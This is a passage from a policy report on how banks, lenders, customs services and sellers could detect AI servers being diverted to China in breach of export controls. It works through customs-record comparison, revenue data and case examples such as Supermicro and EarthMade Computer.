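- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
- A party shares an address with a listed company, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion.
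- A payment that was due to come from a country of concern is rerouted at the last minute through another country or company.

Suppose a bank processes a reseller's first $6 million payment for servers and then asks who will use them. If the reseller refuses to answer, the bank has probably not broken the rule by processing the first payment, but it risks liability if it processes a second one without an answer. Asking after the first payment suits a buyer who places many orders, but it can be too late for a single large purchase.

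The rule also gives banks some reason not to ask for invoices and end-user details, since the answers may oblige them to turn away business and leave them with more to explain. BIS tries to prevent this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But it is difficult to prove that ignorance was deliberate when the same guidance accepts that banks usually have little information about individual transactions.

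Under a letter of credit, a bank may have already promised to pay when it learns that the servers are probably going to a prohibited user. UCP 600 gives it no obvious grounds to refuse, but paying could violate General Prohibition 10. The bank can avoid much of this risk by asking about licences and end users before it issues the letter.

BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists, so a bank has to get a copy from its customer. If the bank also gets the application number, it can check the application's status in a government tracking system, which gives it some protection against a forged copy.

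Later changes have made such questions more useful. In May 2025 BIS issued separate guidance on the diversion of advanced chips, which lists as a warning sign a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run them. Since the licensing change of November 2026, a bank financing a shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia can also ask for either a licence or evidence that the buyer is headquartered in the United States, whereas a year earlier an honest seller might have had no licence to show.

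### What a bank reports

A US bank that suspects export control evasion must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), the two agencies asked banks to mark these reports with the term FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT. The bank enters the term in field 2 of the form, which is for notes to FinCEN, and repeats it in the written account of what happened. Reports about Russia use a different term, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS.

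The term helps investigators find export cases among the many reports that concern other crimes. BIS uses the reports in its investigations and gives priority to those involving advanced technology. An account that gives the model, the quantity, the waybill number and the name of the supposed end user would still help an investigator much more than one that mentions only "electronics", even if both include the term.

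FinCEN and BIS name AI chips and graphics processors among the goods that banks should scrutinize, and some of their warning signs apply to particular methods of payment. One is a letter of credit under which the seller consigns the goods to the buyer's bank and the supporting documents do not name the real end user. When the goods travel by air, the missing end user is the better reason to ask questions, because consignment to the bank is weak evidence of wrongdoing. An airline delivers to the consignee on the waybill, so a bank may ask to be the consignee to keep some control over servers it has financed.

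For open-account payments, the notice singles out those that involve known transshipment countries or mention sensitive technology in the description. An honest cloud company in Singapore that wrote "GPU servers" in its payment message would meet both criteria, while a covert buyer could write only an invoice number. Banks should therefore use the description to select payments for a closer look, but should not be reassured by an uninformative one.

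After a bank files a report, BIS sometimes gives it further information that can establish the bank's knowledge of a violation. BIS then expects the bank to stop financing or servicing the illegal exports, if necessary by closing the customer's account.

### Lenders and lessors

A lender that takes accelerators as collateral can seize and sell them if the borrower does not repay. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia accelerators. A lessor owns the hardware, which it buys from the manufacturer and rents to the user.

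Before paying out, a careful lender would ask for the purchase contract, the serial numbers and any contracts with customers who will rent the computing power. It may also ask the data center's owner to sign an agreement that lets the lender collect the servers if the borrower defaults. This also helps with detection, because it puts the lender in touch with someone who knows whether the borrower rents the space.

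A lessor often pays the manufacturer once the user signs a certificate that the hardware has arrived and works. A dishonest user could sign it while the servers are in a forwarder's warehouse, so for a large order the lessor should send its own technician to inspect the hardware before it pays.

After that, the contract determines how often the lender checks the hardware. Lenders commonly rely on monthly or quarterly reports from the borrower and visit less often. Even quarterly visits would be too infrequent to catch the diversion alleged in the Supermicro case in time, since much of it took place within a few weeks in April and May 2025. A lender could have inspected the servers in early April, found nothing wrong, and returned in July to find replicas in their place.

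Lenders can get better information between visits by requiring the borrower's customers to pay into an account that the lender controls. They can also require the borrower to set up the servers to report their serial numbers and activity regularly. A server that stops reporting may only be under repair, but if two hundred stop in the same week, the lender has good reason to visit.

Lenders, like investigators, want to know whether the servers exist and remain where they should be. They have less financial reason to check who uses them. If the servers stay in Malaysia and a prohibited customer pays its rent on time, the lender's collateral is safe and its income is steady. The lender has a legal reason to care, because General Prohibition 10 covers financing and the government might seize the hardware, but its ordinary checks on repayment would not reveal the problem.

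A lessor may care about where the hardware is for longer than a lender does. A lessor that plans to take the servers back after three years and sell them loses money if they disappear, even if the user has made every payment. A lessor that has agreed to let the user keep the servers for a token sum at the end of the lease has much the same interest as a lender.

Diversion can even make a loan look safer. Suppose a company buys twenty B300 servers at $550,000 each, for a total of $11 million, and borrows 70% of that, or $7.7 million. At the $1.5 million per server quoted in Shenzhen in early September 2026, it could repay the loan by selling six of them there. The lender would get its money back early and might never inspect the other fourteen. Borrowers also repay early for honest reasons, such as finding a cheaper loan. But before a lender gives up its claim on the servers, it can ask where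 the money came from and check that they are still running.

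## Comparing customs records between countries

Companies usually file one declaration when goods leave a country and another when they arrive, and a lie in one may conflict with the other. Customs services and researchers look for these conflicts with a mirror comparison, which checks one country's recorded exports against its partner's recorded imports:

gap = (recorded imports − freight and insurance) − partner's recorded exports

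The formula subtracts freight and insurance because many countries include them in import values, while exporting countries generally leave them out. A negative gap means more value left one country than arrived in the other, and a positive gap means the opposite.

### The twenty servers at both ends

Suppose the Californian manufacturer again sells twenty servers to Portugal for $6 million, and shipping and insuring them costs $60,000. The table shows what the two customs services would record in an honest sale and in six dishonest ones.

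| What happens | US export record | Portuguese import record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies declare the sale honestly | $6 million | $6.06 million | None |
| The importer gives customs a forged invoice for $1.2 million | $6 million | $1.26 million | −$4.8 million |
| The exporter declares $100,000 of adapters, and the importer declares the servers correctly | $100,000 | $6.06 million | $5.9 million |
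| The servers leave for Portugal but go to another country | $6 million | Nothing | −$6 million |
| Both companies use the same inflated invoice for $9 million | $9 million | $9.06 million | None |
| The servers reach Portugal and later leave without a declaration | $6 million | $6.06 million | None |
| Smugglers move the servers without declaring them at either end | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Comparing customs records can expose a false invoice when the exporter's and importer's declarations differ. A covert buyer may have a reason to lie only to the exporting country, which restricts the hardware, and to declare it truthfully on arrival. Launderers who control both the exporting and importing companies can easily give the same false invoice to both customs agencies, so a unit-value test is more likely to find them.

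Mirror comparison also fails when goods are diverted after an accurately declared delivery. In the alleged Supermicro diversion, the records for the journeys from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia could have matched. The servers then allegedly left for China in unmarked boxes. A mirror comparison would have missed this last journey if nobody declared the servers, or if the export and import declarations gave the same false description.

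Comparing customs records might have made the scheme uncovered by Operation Gatekeeper easier to detect. The export filings for the "adapters" named an air freight facility near Toronto as the final destination, while a bill of lading named a recipient in Hong Kong. If the goods only passed through Canada, Canadian customs may have had no import declaration to match the American filings. Any such gap would have appeared only in a comparison of individual filings, not in published statistics, because the United States and Canada use each other's import records to compile their export figures.

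Even an honest sale can produce a gap if the analyst guesses the freight cost. Assuming that freight and insurance add 6% to the value of all goods would reduce the Portuguese figure to about $5.72 million and create a false gap of about $283,000, almost the price of a server. Expensive hardware is particularly prone to this error because freight is a small part of its value.

### The Australian electronics case

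Australian investigators used mismatched declarations to examine the electronics exports described earlier. The exports were part of a scheme that moved more than A$500 million through Australian bank accounts. FATF and the Egmont Group report that the drug money had first gone to accounts in South East Asia.

The Australian Border Force began investigating the case in 2017 after a referral from another country. Its officers used software and manual checks to compare export declarations with the corresponding import declarations. In principle the two should match because they describe the same consignment. Discrepancies gave the officers reason to suspect misinvoicing, and they combined these with financial and criminal intelligence to map the network.

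The same approach could work for accelerators. If an exporter declared 100 accelerators at $3,000 each and the importer declared them at their true price of $30,000 each, the two declared totals would differ by $2.7 million. But the importing country would have to share its records, and the importer would have to declare the shipment accurately.

The A$500 million is the amount that moved through bank accounts. FATF and the Egmont Group do not report the size of the gap in the trade records or how many honest exporters had mismatched declarations. Because the referral came first, the case is good evidence that mirror comparison helps investigators understand a network they already suspect, but weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one.

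### Trade transparency units

Published trade statistics combine all shipments under a customs code, so investigators need individual declarations to find a particular sale. A trade transparency unit exchanges these declarations with other countries and compares them. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) set up its unit in 2004. The unit's premise is that governments on both sides of a trade must be able to compare the data, according to *US Trade and Transparency Unit targets global trade-based money laundering schemes* (Smith, 2015), an article by an ICE writer.

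To compare customs records with the United States, a country first needs a customs cooperation agreement with the US, which had 80 such agreements in March 2019. The country then negotiates the details with ICE, gets access to an American computer system called DARTTS and receives training, according to *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (US Government Accountability Office, 2020). American investigators can see every partner's trade data in DARTTS, along with financial records from FinCEN. A partner's officials can see only their own country's data and the US data that concern it.

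By April 2020 ICE had set up units in 17 partner countries, twelve of them in Latin America. The program did not then cover Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan, Thailand or Canada, the places that come up most often in the accelerator cases. Later agreements may have changed that.

Most partners exchanged data monthly, but Britain only once a year. Much of the alleged Supermicro diversion took place within a few weeks, so even a monthly exchange might have revealed a discrepancy only after the servers had gone.

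Matching the records is also difficult because countries do not give a shipment a common identification number. Suppose the American record shows twenty servers leaving on March 3, and a trading partner's records show twelve arriving on March 5 and eight on March 9. An analyst has to work out from the companies, weights and descriptions whether these are the same twenty. If both countries recorded the air waybill number, matching them would be much easier.

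Units can take years to start work and can later stop. Australia signed its agreement in 2012, and iTnews' *Customs targets trade exploits with US computer system* reported that Australian customs officers would be able to see both sides of a transaction. But the unit didn't become fully operational until 2017, the year the Border Force began examining the electronics exports. Argentina and the United States stopped sharing data from 2011 to 2015 because American officials were concerned about corruption in the Argentine government.

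Smith credits ICE's unit and the targeting center it belongs to with 173 arrests and more than $168 million in seized assets in fiscal year 2014. GAO also describes successes, including a cigarette-smuggling case in which the Panamanian unit's analysis contributed to four arrests and the seizure of over $10 million in cigarettes. But the State Department stopped funding partner units after 2013, partly because it saw too little evidence that the program worked. ICE had no system for measuring its results, so it is hard to say whether the arrests justified the cost.

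Foreign units often look for unpaid duty and stop investigating once they find it. This would be a serious weakness with AI hardware, because many countries charge no duty on computers, so a false declaration may cost the importing government nothing.

GAO's *Countering Illicit Finance and Trade* found that the American unit did most of its analysis when agents asked for help with an existing investigation, and did not routinely search DARTTS for new patterns. ICE also argued that its agreements with other countries prevented it from freely sharing their data with other US agencies, which had to request access. An export control investigator would therefore usually need to suspect a company before the unit looked at its shipments.

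### Global Financial Integrity's estimates

Researchers without access to individual declarations apply mirror comparison to national statistics. The best-known estimates come from Global Financial Integrity (GFI), an American think tank. GFI adjusts for freight and insurance, then compares exports with imports for each pair of countries and each six-digit HS code (*Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)*, 2026).

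Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia, 2013–2022* (2026) estimates the region's gaps at $824 billion in 2013 and $1.69 trillion in 2022. The table gives its figures for five countries.

| Country | Total gap, 2013–2022 | Average gap as a share of trade |
|---|---|---|
| China | $6.96 trillion | 24.9% |
| Thailand | $1.18 trillion | 23.4% |
| India | $1.06 trillion | 21.8% |
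| Malaysia | $872 billion | 23.6% |
| Philippines | $288 billion | 25.6% |

GFI cautions that these gaps indicate risk and do not measure criminal proceeds precisely, but in the same report it describes trillions of dollars as smuggled out, laundered or lost to governments. The caution is better supported than that description. *Trade Integrity* (2024), also from GFI, put trade misinvoicing at $1.6 trillion a year, less than GFI's later figure for developing Asia alone in 2022.

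The method can produce large gaps from honest disagreements. In a study of developing Europe, GFI defines the value gap as an absolute difference, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of canceling out. Suppose an exporter classifies $6 million of accelerator boards as computers, and the importer classifies them as computer parts. The importing country's records then show $6 million less in computers than the exporting country's, and $6 million more in parts. The total gap is $12 million, even though both companies declared the right price and quantity.

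Trading hubs have a similar effect. Suppose a Malaysian company buys $6 million of American servers that pass through Singapore. American export records may give Singapore as the destination, while Malaysian import records give the United States as the origin. The exports then seem to have no matching import in Singapore, and the Malaysian imports seem to have no matching export from the United States. A Singaporean trader may also add a markup, which raises the Malaysian figure further.

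Annual statistics also show a gap in both years if servers leave on December 30 and arrive on January 2. Air cargo reduces this problem, but it can still occur when servers wait several months in a customs warehouse.

GFI finds a gap of 23.8% in the Maldives, close to the figures for China and Malaysia, and interprets high ratios across the region as evidence of deep structural problems. The similarity of the ratios in such different economies is a reason to doubt this interpretation, since ordinary recording differences could produce much of the gap everywhere.

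Cobham, Jansky and Mares (2021), economists who study the scale of trade mispricing, call GFI's estimates "not very reliable". They accept that mispricing happens, because a few studies using confidential customs data have confirmed it, but those studies cover too few countries to give a reliable total.

Banks face the same problems with individual sales. Global Trade Review's *Trade misinvoicing “pervasive and rising” across Asia* describes a trade finance industry paper on checking prices. Byron McKinney, who co-wrote the paper, points out that invoices often combine freight and insurance with the price of the goods. The paper recommends mirror comparison for choosing which trade routes to examine, not for judging individual invoices.

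Italy's financial intelligence unit and the Bank of Italy compared four years of Italian trade statistics with those of partner countries, using a statistical model to remove the main lawful causes of the gaps. The unit then looked for unusual flows by country and type of product. FATF and the Egmont Group report that it linked some of its findings to potentially illicit transactions. These findings don't give a national total for false invoicing, but investigators can act on them.

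GFI's figures are of little use for judging the trade in AI servers. They cover all goods and end in 2022, the year the United States introduced its controls on advanced accelerators. GFI's regional grouping includes Malaysia and Thailand but not Singapore or Taiwan. United Nations statistics usually list Taiwan's trade under a label for unspecified parts of Asia.

### Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore

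Sales records can differ from shipping records by billions of dollars without anyone having lied. A large company may buy through an office in one country and have the hardware delivered to another. In the fiscal year ending January 2025, Nvidia billed over $23 billion of sales to Singapore, or 18% of its revenue. It noted that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere", according to a letter from senior members of two committees, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Most of the hardware would therefore be missing from Singapore's customs records.

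EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Singapore revenue rose to $10.156 billion, or 22% of its total revenue, in the quarter ending July 2025. Nvidia then began to sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately.

Nvidia has since restated its revenue for the July 2025 quarter by customer headquarters, which allows a comparison with the original figures by billing location. Nvidia (2026) attributes only $959 million of that quarter's revenue to customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. At least $9.2 billion of the sales billed to Singapore must therefore have been to companies based in one of those three places. This supports the explanation that Singapore was mainly a billing address, but it doesn't show that every shipment was lawful. Customers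 based in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for almost $4 billion of revenue in the same quarter, and some of that may have been billed to Singapore.

Nvidia's latest revenue figures are larger but no more informative about where the hardware went. In the quarter ending July 26, 2026, its revenue was $96.2 billion, including $27.0 billion from customers headquartered in Taiwan, $7.9 billion from those in China and $1.3 billion from those outside the United States, Taiwan and China. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may be somewhere other than the buyer's headquarters.

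Many of Nvidia's customers in Taiwan build servers for other companies. According to Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to its annual accounts, about 76% of data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in the last fiscal year was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. If nearly all of the $42.3 billion from Taiwan was data-center revenue, about $10 billion of hardware went to end customers in other countries, which the accounts do not list.

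The Financial Times reported that Nvidia's Singapore business had $104 billion in external revenue in 2025, up 72%, according to Slashdot's summary, *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). This is much higher than the billing-address figures, but it may cover different sales. Like those figures, it does not show how much hardware entered Singapore.

The change in reporting became controversial because of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia put on its no-sell list in June 2025. In their letter, the senators allege that Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of Nvidia's chips between March 2024 and June 2025, and ask whether Nvidia misled tax authorities or financial regulators. An audit expert quoted in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) called the timing of the change "curious".

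At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang said the new basis helped shareholders understand where the chips were being shipped. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, objected that it does not show where they were shipped, and Nvidia's warning supports him. Huang agreed to give the Senate Banking Committee a full account of the chips sold or shipped to Singapore, Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). If that account lists delivery addresses and dates, customs services could compare it with their import records.

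A hub country could also estimate how many imported servers should still be in the country. Suppose it records $4 billion of AI server imports in a year and $1 billion of exports. At $300,000 each, 10,000 servers should remain, and at roughly 10 kilowatts each they would need 100 megawatts before cooling. If the country's new data centers have only 40 megawatts, many servers are in storage or have left the country. This check can reveal undeclared exports that a mirror comparison would miss, but the customs service would first have to separate AI servers from cheaper computers under the same code.

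### Software that looks for unusual records

Customs services receive too many declarations to compare by hand, so researchers have built software to pick out the suspicious ones. They would usually train it on past declarations labeled honest or fraudulent, but reliable labels are scarce for the reasons Barabesi and colleagues gave.

Fraud is also rare, so even accurate software produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 declarations are false, and the software flags 90% of the false ones and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 false declarations and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A customs service might still find this useful, since officers would check 1,089 declarations instead of 100,000.

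Because labeled records are scarce, many researchers use anomaly detection, in which software learns what ordinary records look like and flags those that differ. Datta, Muthiah and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade*, built such a system using US import bills of lading from 2015 to 2017. They gave it ten details of each shipment, including weight, quantity, HS code, carrier, ports, origin and destination. The software compresses each record into a few numbers, learns to tell real records from artificial ones, and then flags new records that look unlikely to be real.

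Datta and colleagues report that their system outperformed comparable methods on trade data. In a test of the basic idea on invented two-dimensional points, it had an average precision of about 0.9 out of 1, compared with about 0.8 for a common alternative. But they had no confirmed cases of illegal timber to learn from, so their results do not show how many flagged shipments were illegal.

The system would need different data for AI servers, which mostly travel by air and so have no bill of lading. It also depends on clean training records. If covert buyers had been sending "adapters" to the same freight facility for a year, the software might learn to treat those shipments as normal.

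Other researchers use the same United Nations statistics as GFI. Bin Ramli's aluminium study used an isolation forest, which repeatedly divides the records at random and ranks them by how quickly each one ends up alone. Unusual records are separated after only a few divisions. He also found that recorded exports exceeded recorded imports, and interpreted missing destinations as a deliberate attempt to prevent export and import records from being compared. That is possible, but statistical offices also withhold destinations to protect companies' confidential information.

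A high accuracy score can be misleading if the researcher has no confirmed frauds to check it against. In *Pattern Recognition of Illicit E-Waste Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) sorted products into four groups by price, volume and trends, then trained a second program to predict each product's group from the same kind of information. The program was right 100% of the time, which confirms that it could reproduce the groups, but not that any shipment contained illegal waste. The data are also puzzling because the paper is about e-waste, but its description of its methods refers to chapter 39 of the Harmonized System, which covers plastics.

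Choi's study of import declarations, described earlier, is more informative because it compared its results with real penalties. But officers chose which imports to inspect, and the penalties were mostly for declaring too little. A covert buyer who paid the full price and lied about the end user would not fit that pattern.

Bin Ramli, Choi, and Datta and colleagues did not test their methods on diverted accelerators. A researcher with access to customs data could start by mixing the export filings from Operation Gatekeeper with ordinary filings for electrical parts from the same months, then count how many of the Gatekeeper filings each method found and how many honest exporters it flagged.

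The result would still be uncertain because so few cases are known. If the software found eight of ten known shipments, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The test should also include shipments from a different smuggling group, since software trained to recognize vague "adapter" filings sent to Toronto might miss servers declared under their real name and sent to a false customer in Thailand.

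## How the checks would work together on one large purchase

Suppose a covert buyer wants 10,000 accelerators for a data center in China. At eight per server, the buyer needs 1,250 servers, which cost $375 million at the invented price of $300,000 each. A company in Malaysia, the nominal buyer, orders the servers from a reseller in California. The Malaysian company pays $150 million with the covert buyer's money and borrows the other $225 million from a lender that takes the servers as collateral. The servers fly to Malaysia and leave for China a few weeks later in new boxes.

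The invoice gives the true price, quantity and product name, so the only lie before delivery is that the Malaysian company will use the servers itself. The table shows the records the order creates, again assuming that each server weighs 150 kilograms.

| Who | What they have on file | What could look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and maker | The order, a statement of end use and 1,250 serial numbers | The buyer has never run a data center, or its site lacks the power for one |
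| Malaysian company's bank | $150 million arriving and leaving | The money came from a company with no visible interest in a Malaysian data center |
| Seller's bank | $375 million from the named buyer and its lender | Probably nothing |
| Airlines and forwarders | 187.5 tonnes arriving in Malaysia and a similar weight leaving | The two weights match, a few weeks apart |
| US customs | Export declarations for 1,250 servers | The end user, if an officer looks into the company |
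| Malaysian customs | Import declarations, and any export declarations | An importer of servers starts exporting "computer parts" |
| Lender | The loan contract, serial numbers and inspection reports | Servers that do not switch on or that stop reporting |

The seller, the Malaysian company's bank, the lender and US customs can all act before the servers leave California. Forwarders and customs officers in Malaysia get their best evidence only when the second journey begins, and they may have a few days to use it.

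The Malaysian company's bank can later check whether the company is paying roughly enough for electricity to run the servers. At 10 kilowatts each, 1,250 servers running constantly would use about 9 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, not counting cooling. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company would owe about $900,000 a month, either directly or through its rent.

These records are hard to bring together. The bank knows about the money and the forwarder knows about the second journey, but they have no ordinary way to share what they know. Governments do not always share information either. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that US investigators gave it little help with its server cases despite repeated requests.

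### The same order at 100 and at 100,000 accelerators

| | 100 accelerators | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 13 | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| Cost | $3.9 million | $375 million | $3.75 billion |
| Weight | 2 tonnes | 187.5 tonnes | 1,875 tonnes |
| Large cargo aircraft, at 100 tonnes each | Part of one | 2 | 19 |
| Power before cooling | 130 kilowatts | 12.5 megawatts | 125 megawatts |

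An order for 100 accelerators leaves few records that stand out. The buyer may not need a loan, in which case no lender would inspect the servers. Many office buildings could supply the 130 kilowatts required, and a shipment of two tonnes would attract no attention at an airport. The main checks are the seller's review and the bank's knowledge of its customer. A seller should also add up each customer's orders over several months, because several small orders can amount to a large purchase.

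A purchase of 100,000 accelerators gives almost everyone involved reason to look closely, because few companies can raise $3.75 billion and few sites in Southeast Asia have 125 megawatts to spare. But a sale that large is also worth a great deal to the people who are supposed to question it. At the same price per server, Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases in the Supermicro case would come to about 67,000 accelerators. Compliance staff in that case held shipments, but insiders allegedly worked to lift the holds.

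Outside checks may be most useful on an order of 10,000 units, which is large enough to need a lender and a substantial power supply but small enough that a seller could treat the buyer as one good customer among many.

### How many alarms would be false

Any of these checks would also flag some honest buyers. Suppose customs handles 100,000 consignments of computing hardware in a year, and 200 of them are being diverted from their declared destinations. If a check flags 80% of the diverted consignments and 2% of the honest ones, it produces 160 correct flags and 1,996 false ones, so only about 7% of the flags are correct.

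Officers could wait until a second check of equal quality also flags a consignment. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second check would flag 80% of the 160 diverted consignments, which is 128, and 2% of the 1,996 honest ones, which is about 40. About 76% of the consignments flagged twice would be diverted, but 72 diverted consignments would be missed instead of 40.

| When officers act | Diverted consignments found | Honest consignments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
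|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the consignment | 160 | 1,996 | 7% |
| Both independent checks flag it | 128 | 40 | 76% |
| Either independent check flags it | 192 | 3,952 | 5% |

The number of flags officers should require depends on what they will do next. Phoning a landlord takes little effort, so one flag is enough to justify it. Detaining $15 million of servers can badly hurt an honest company, so officers should normally want two.

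A 7% success rate may be manageable. Resolving the 2,156 flags from a single check would occupy about ten officers for a year if each flag took one day, or about fifty if each took a five-day visit abroad. The Trump administration has asked Congress for 1,077 positions at BIS for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls.

The result also depends heavily on how common diversion is, which nobody knows. The share of the single check's flags that are correct would be below 1% with 20 diverted consignments instead of 200, and about 45% with 2,000. Customs can raise this share by applying the check to a riskier group, such as first orders from companies with no data center, instead of to all computing hardware.

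A large order is more likely to be falsely flagged if it ships in several consignments and customs checks each one separately. If an honest company's 1,250 servers arrive in 25 consignments of 50, and each consignment has an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is about 40%. Customs would do better to assess the whole order once.

### Why consistent false documents defeat a second check

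The 76% figure holds only if officers learn something new from the second check. Suppose the seller asks the Malaysian company for proof of its data center and receives a forged lease. If the bank then asks for the same proof, it gets the same lease, so the second check adds nothing. In the extreme case, where the two checks always agree, officers still have 160 correct flags and 1,996 false ones.

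Comparing documents has the same weakness. If one person prepared the invoice, the packing list and the end-use statement, their agreement shows only that the person was careful, not that three independent sources support the same account.

Honest buyers can also fail more than one check for the same reason. A start-up with six employees might worry both the seller and the bank because it is new. If half of the 1,996 honest consignments that fail the first check also fail the second, officers would have 998 false flags and 128 correct ones, so only about 11% of the flags would be correct.

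A useful second check therefore relies on information from someone the buyer does not control. For the Malaysian order, that could be the electricity company, the landlord or a technician who switches on servers the lender chooses. An insider can still lie, as insiders allegedly did at Supermicro, but the covert buyer then needs more people to keep the secret.

The ALX Solutions case shows how warning signs can come from separate records. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with using the Californian company to send advanced chips to China through forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. The defendants allegedly classified the chips as EAR99, the category for goods not on a specific control list, and named freight forwarders as the final recipients. ALX received about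 $1 million from a company in China that did not appear on any of the shipments.

A bank could have looked up the founding date in a company register and seen the Chinese payer in its own records. Customs could have questioned the classification and the recipients. Many honest companies would show one of these signs, but few would show all four.

### EarthMade Computer

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) identifies the man arrested in the San Gabriel Valley in October 2026 as Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export control law, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

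Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China without licences. The group allegedly submitted documents naming permitted end users and destinations. An FBI official alleges in the Department of Justice's announcement that Lui's customer was the Chinese government.

In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and sent them from California to Malaysia. One of Lui's alleged partners later told an official there that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China.

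Kovar reports that, according to the indictment, two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. That would buy about 625 servers at $281,000 each. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be about 5,000, half the size of the illustrative order.

The payments were probably the easiest part of the alleged scheme to question. A shipping company moves other people's goods and has little use for hundreds of AI servers. EarthMade's bank could have seen who was paying without reading an invoice, and it had several chances to ask about the payments, which averaged about $17.6 million a month. The shipping companies might have been handling money for a customer, but in that case the bank needed the customer's name.

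### How the known cases came to light

The table lists who is known to have noticed something in six US cases. That person did not necessarily start the investigation.

| Case | Who noticed | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Thai orders of 2023 and 2024 | The seller, the chip maker and an anonymous informant | An end user that the chip maker could not verify; emails about the orders |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Export officials, a warehouse company and an employee | Boards at an airport; workers changing labels; boxes in an office |
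| ALX Solutions | Export officials | A failed end-use check in Singapore |
| Janford Realtor | Law enforcement | Two of the four alleged exports, which it stopped |
| Supermicro | The seller's compliance staff | Purchases that outgrew the buyer's apparent capacity |
| EarthMade Computer | A Malaysian official | A co-conspirator's statement that 27 servers had gone to China |

Officials appear most often, followed by sellers and by people who saw the goods or the emails. No bank appears, although money from abroad was a warning sign in at least four of the cases. This is weak evidence that banks missed the sign, because US law forbids them from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Investigators may have relied on reports that the public will never hear about.

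Journalists do not appear in the table either, but they have influenced policy. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the new licence rule followed reporting that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling.

The greater problem is that the table leaves out every scheme that went undetected. Suppose there are twenty schemes, ten with false product names and ten with accurate names but a false end user. If officials find five of the first group and one of the second, five of the six schemes they know about will involve false names. They might conclude that smugglers nearly always rename the goods, and spend their time inspecting shipments rather than checking end users.

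Known cases are also old. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most export control investigations take years to develop. The EarthMade charges of 2026, for example, concern sales in 2023 and 2024. The table is therefore weak evidence of what covert buyers do now.

### Serial numbers and narrower customs codes

Officials and companies could make false documents harder to use by tying each one to particular machines. The simplest way is to list serial numbers on the invoice. For the Malaysian order, the seller would attach a file with the serial numbers of the 1,250 servers and, ideally, of the 10,000 accelerators inside them. The lender and customs would keep copies. If one of those servers were later found in China, investigators could trace it to an invoice, a buyer and a payment.

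Sellers can do this without a change in the law, and lenders can require it by contract. It should cost little, because makers already keep the numbers for warranties and repairs. Sellers may object that a shared list would reveal their customers to competitors. A registry that stores only coded numbers, as some invoice registries do, would reduce that risk.

A list of serial numbers is useful only if someone compares it with the running machines, since people can swap stickers. Repairs also change the serial numbers inside a server, so an honest owner needs a way to report replaced parts.

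A separate customs code for servers with restricted accelerators would keep their trade totals apart from those for cheaper computers. Malaysian customs could then more easily estimate how many of these servers should still be in the country.

The six-digit codes change slowly because countries have to agree on them, and the World Customs Organization usually revises them about every five years. A single country can add its own longer codes much sooner. The United States already asks some importers whether their goods meet the technical limits for its chip tariff, so it could ask exporters a similar question.

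Companies would have to update their software and reclassify products whenever the limits changed. Disputes like the one over the CMP 170HX would probably become more common. An exporter can also enter the wrong code. In the Malaysian order, the code would be correct but would contain no information about the end user.

### Checking where accelerators are

Location verification tests whether an accelerator is still where its owner says it is. One method measures how long the accelerator takes to answer a signal from a computer at a known place:

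maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 kilometers per second. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from an accelerator in 5 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most about 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so an accelerator there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer. A slow answer is less informative, because a busy network can delay a signal from the next building. The accelerator also has to sign its answer with a secret key, so that the checker knows which chip replied.

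The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and location signals. A location signal would be much stronger evidence than a statement by the Malaysian company, which would repeat the original lie, because the signal would come from the machine itself.

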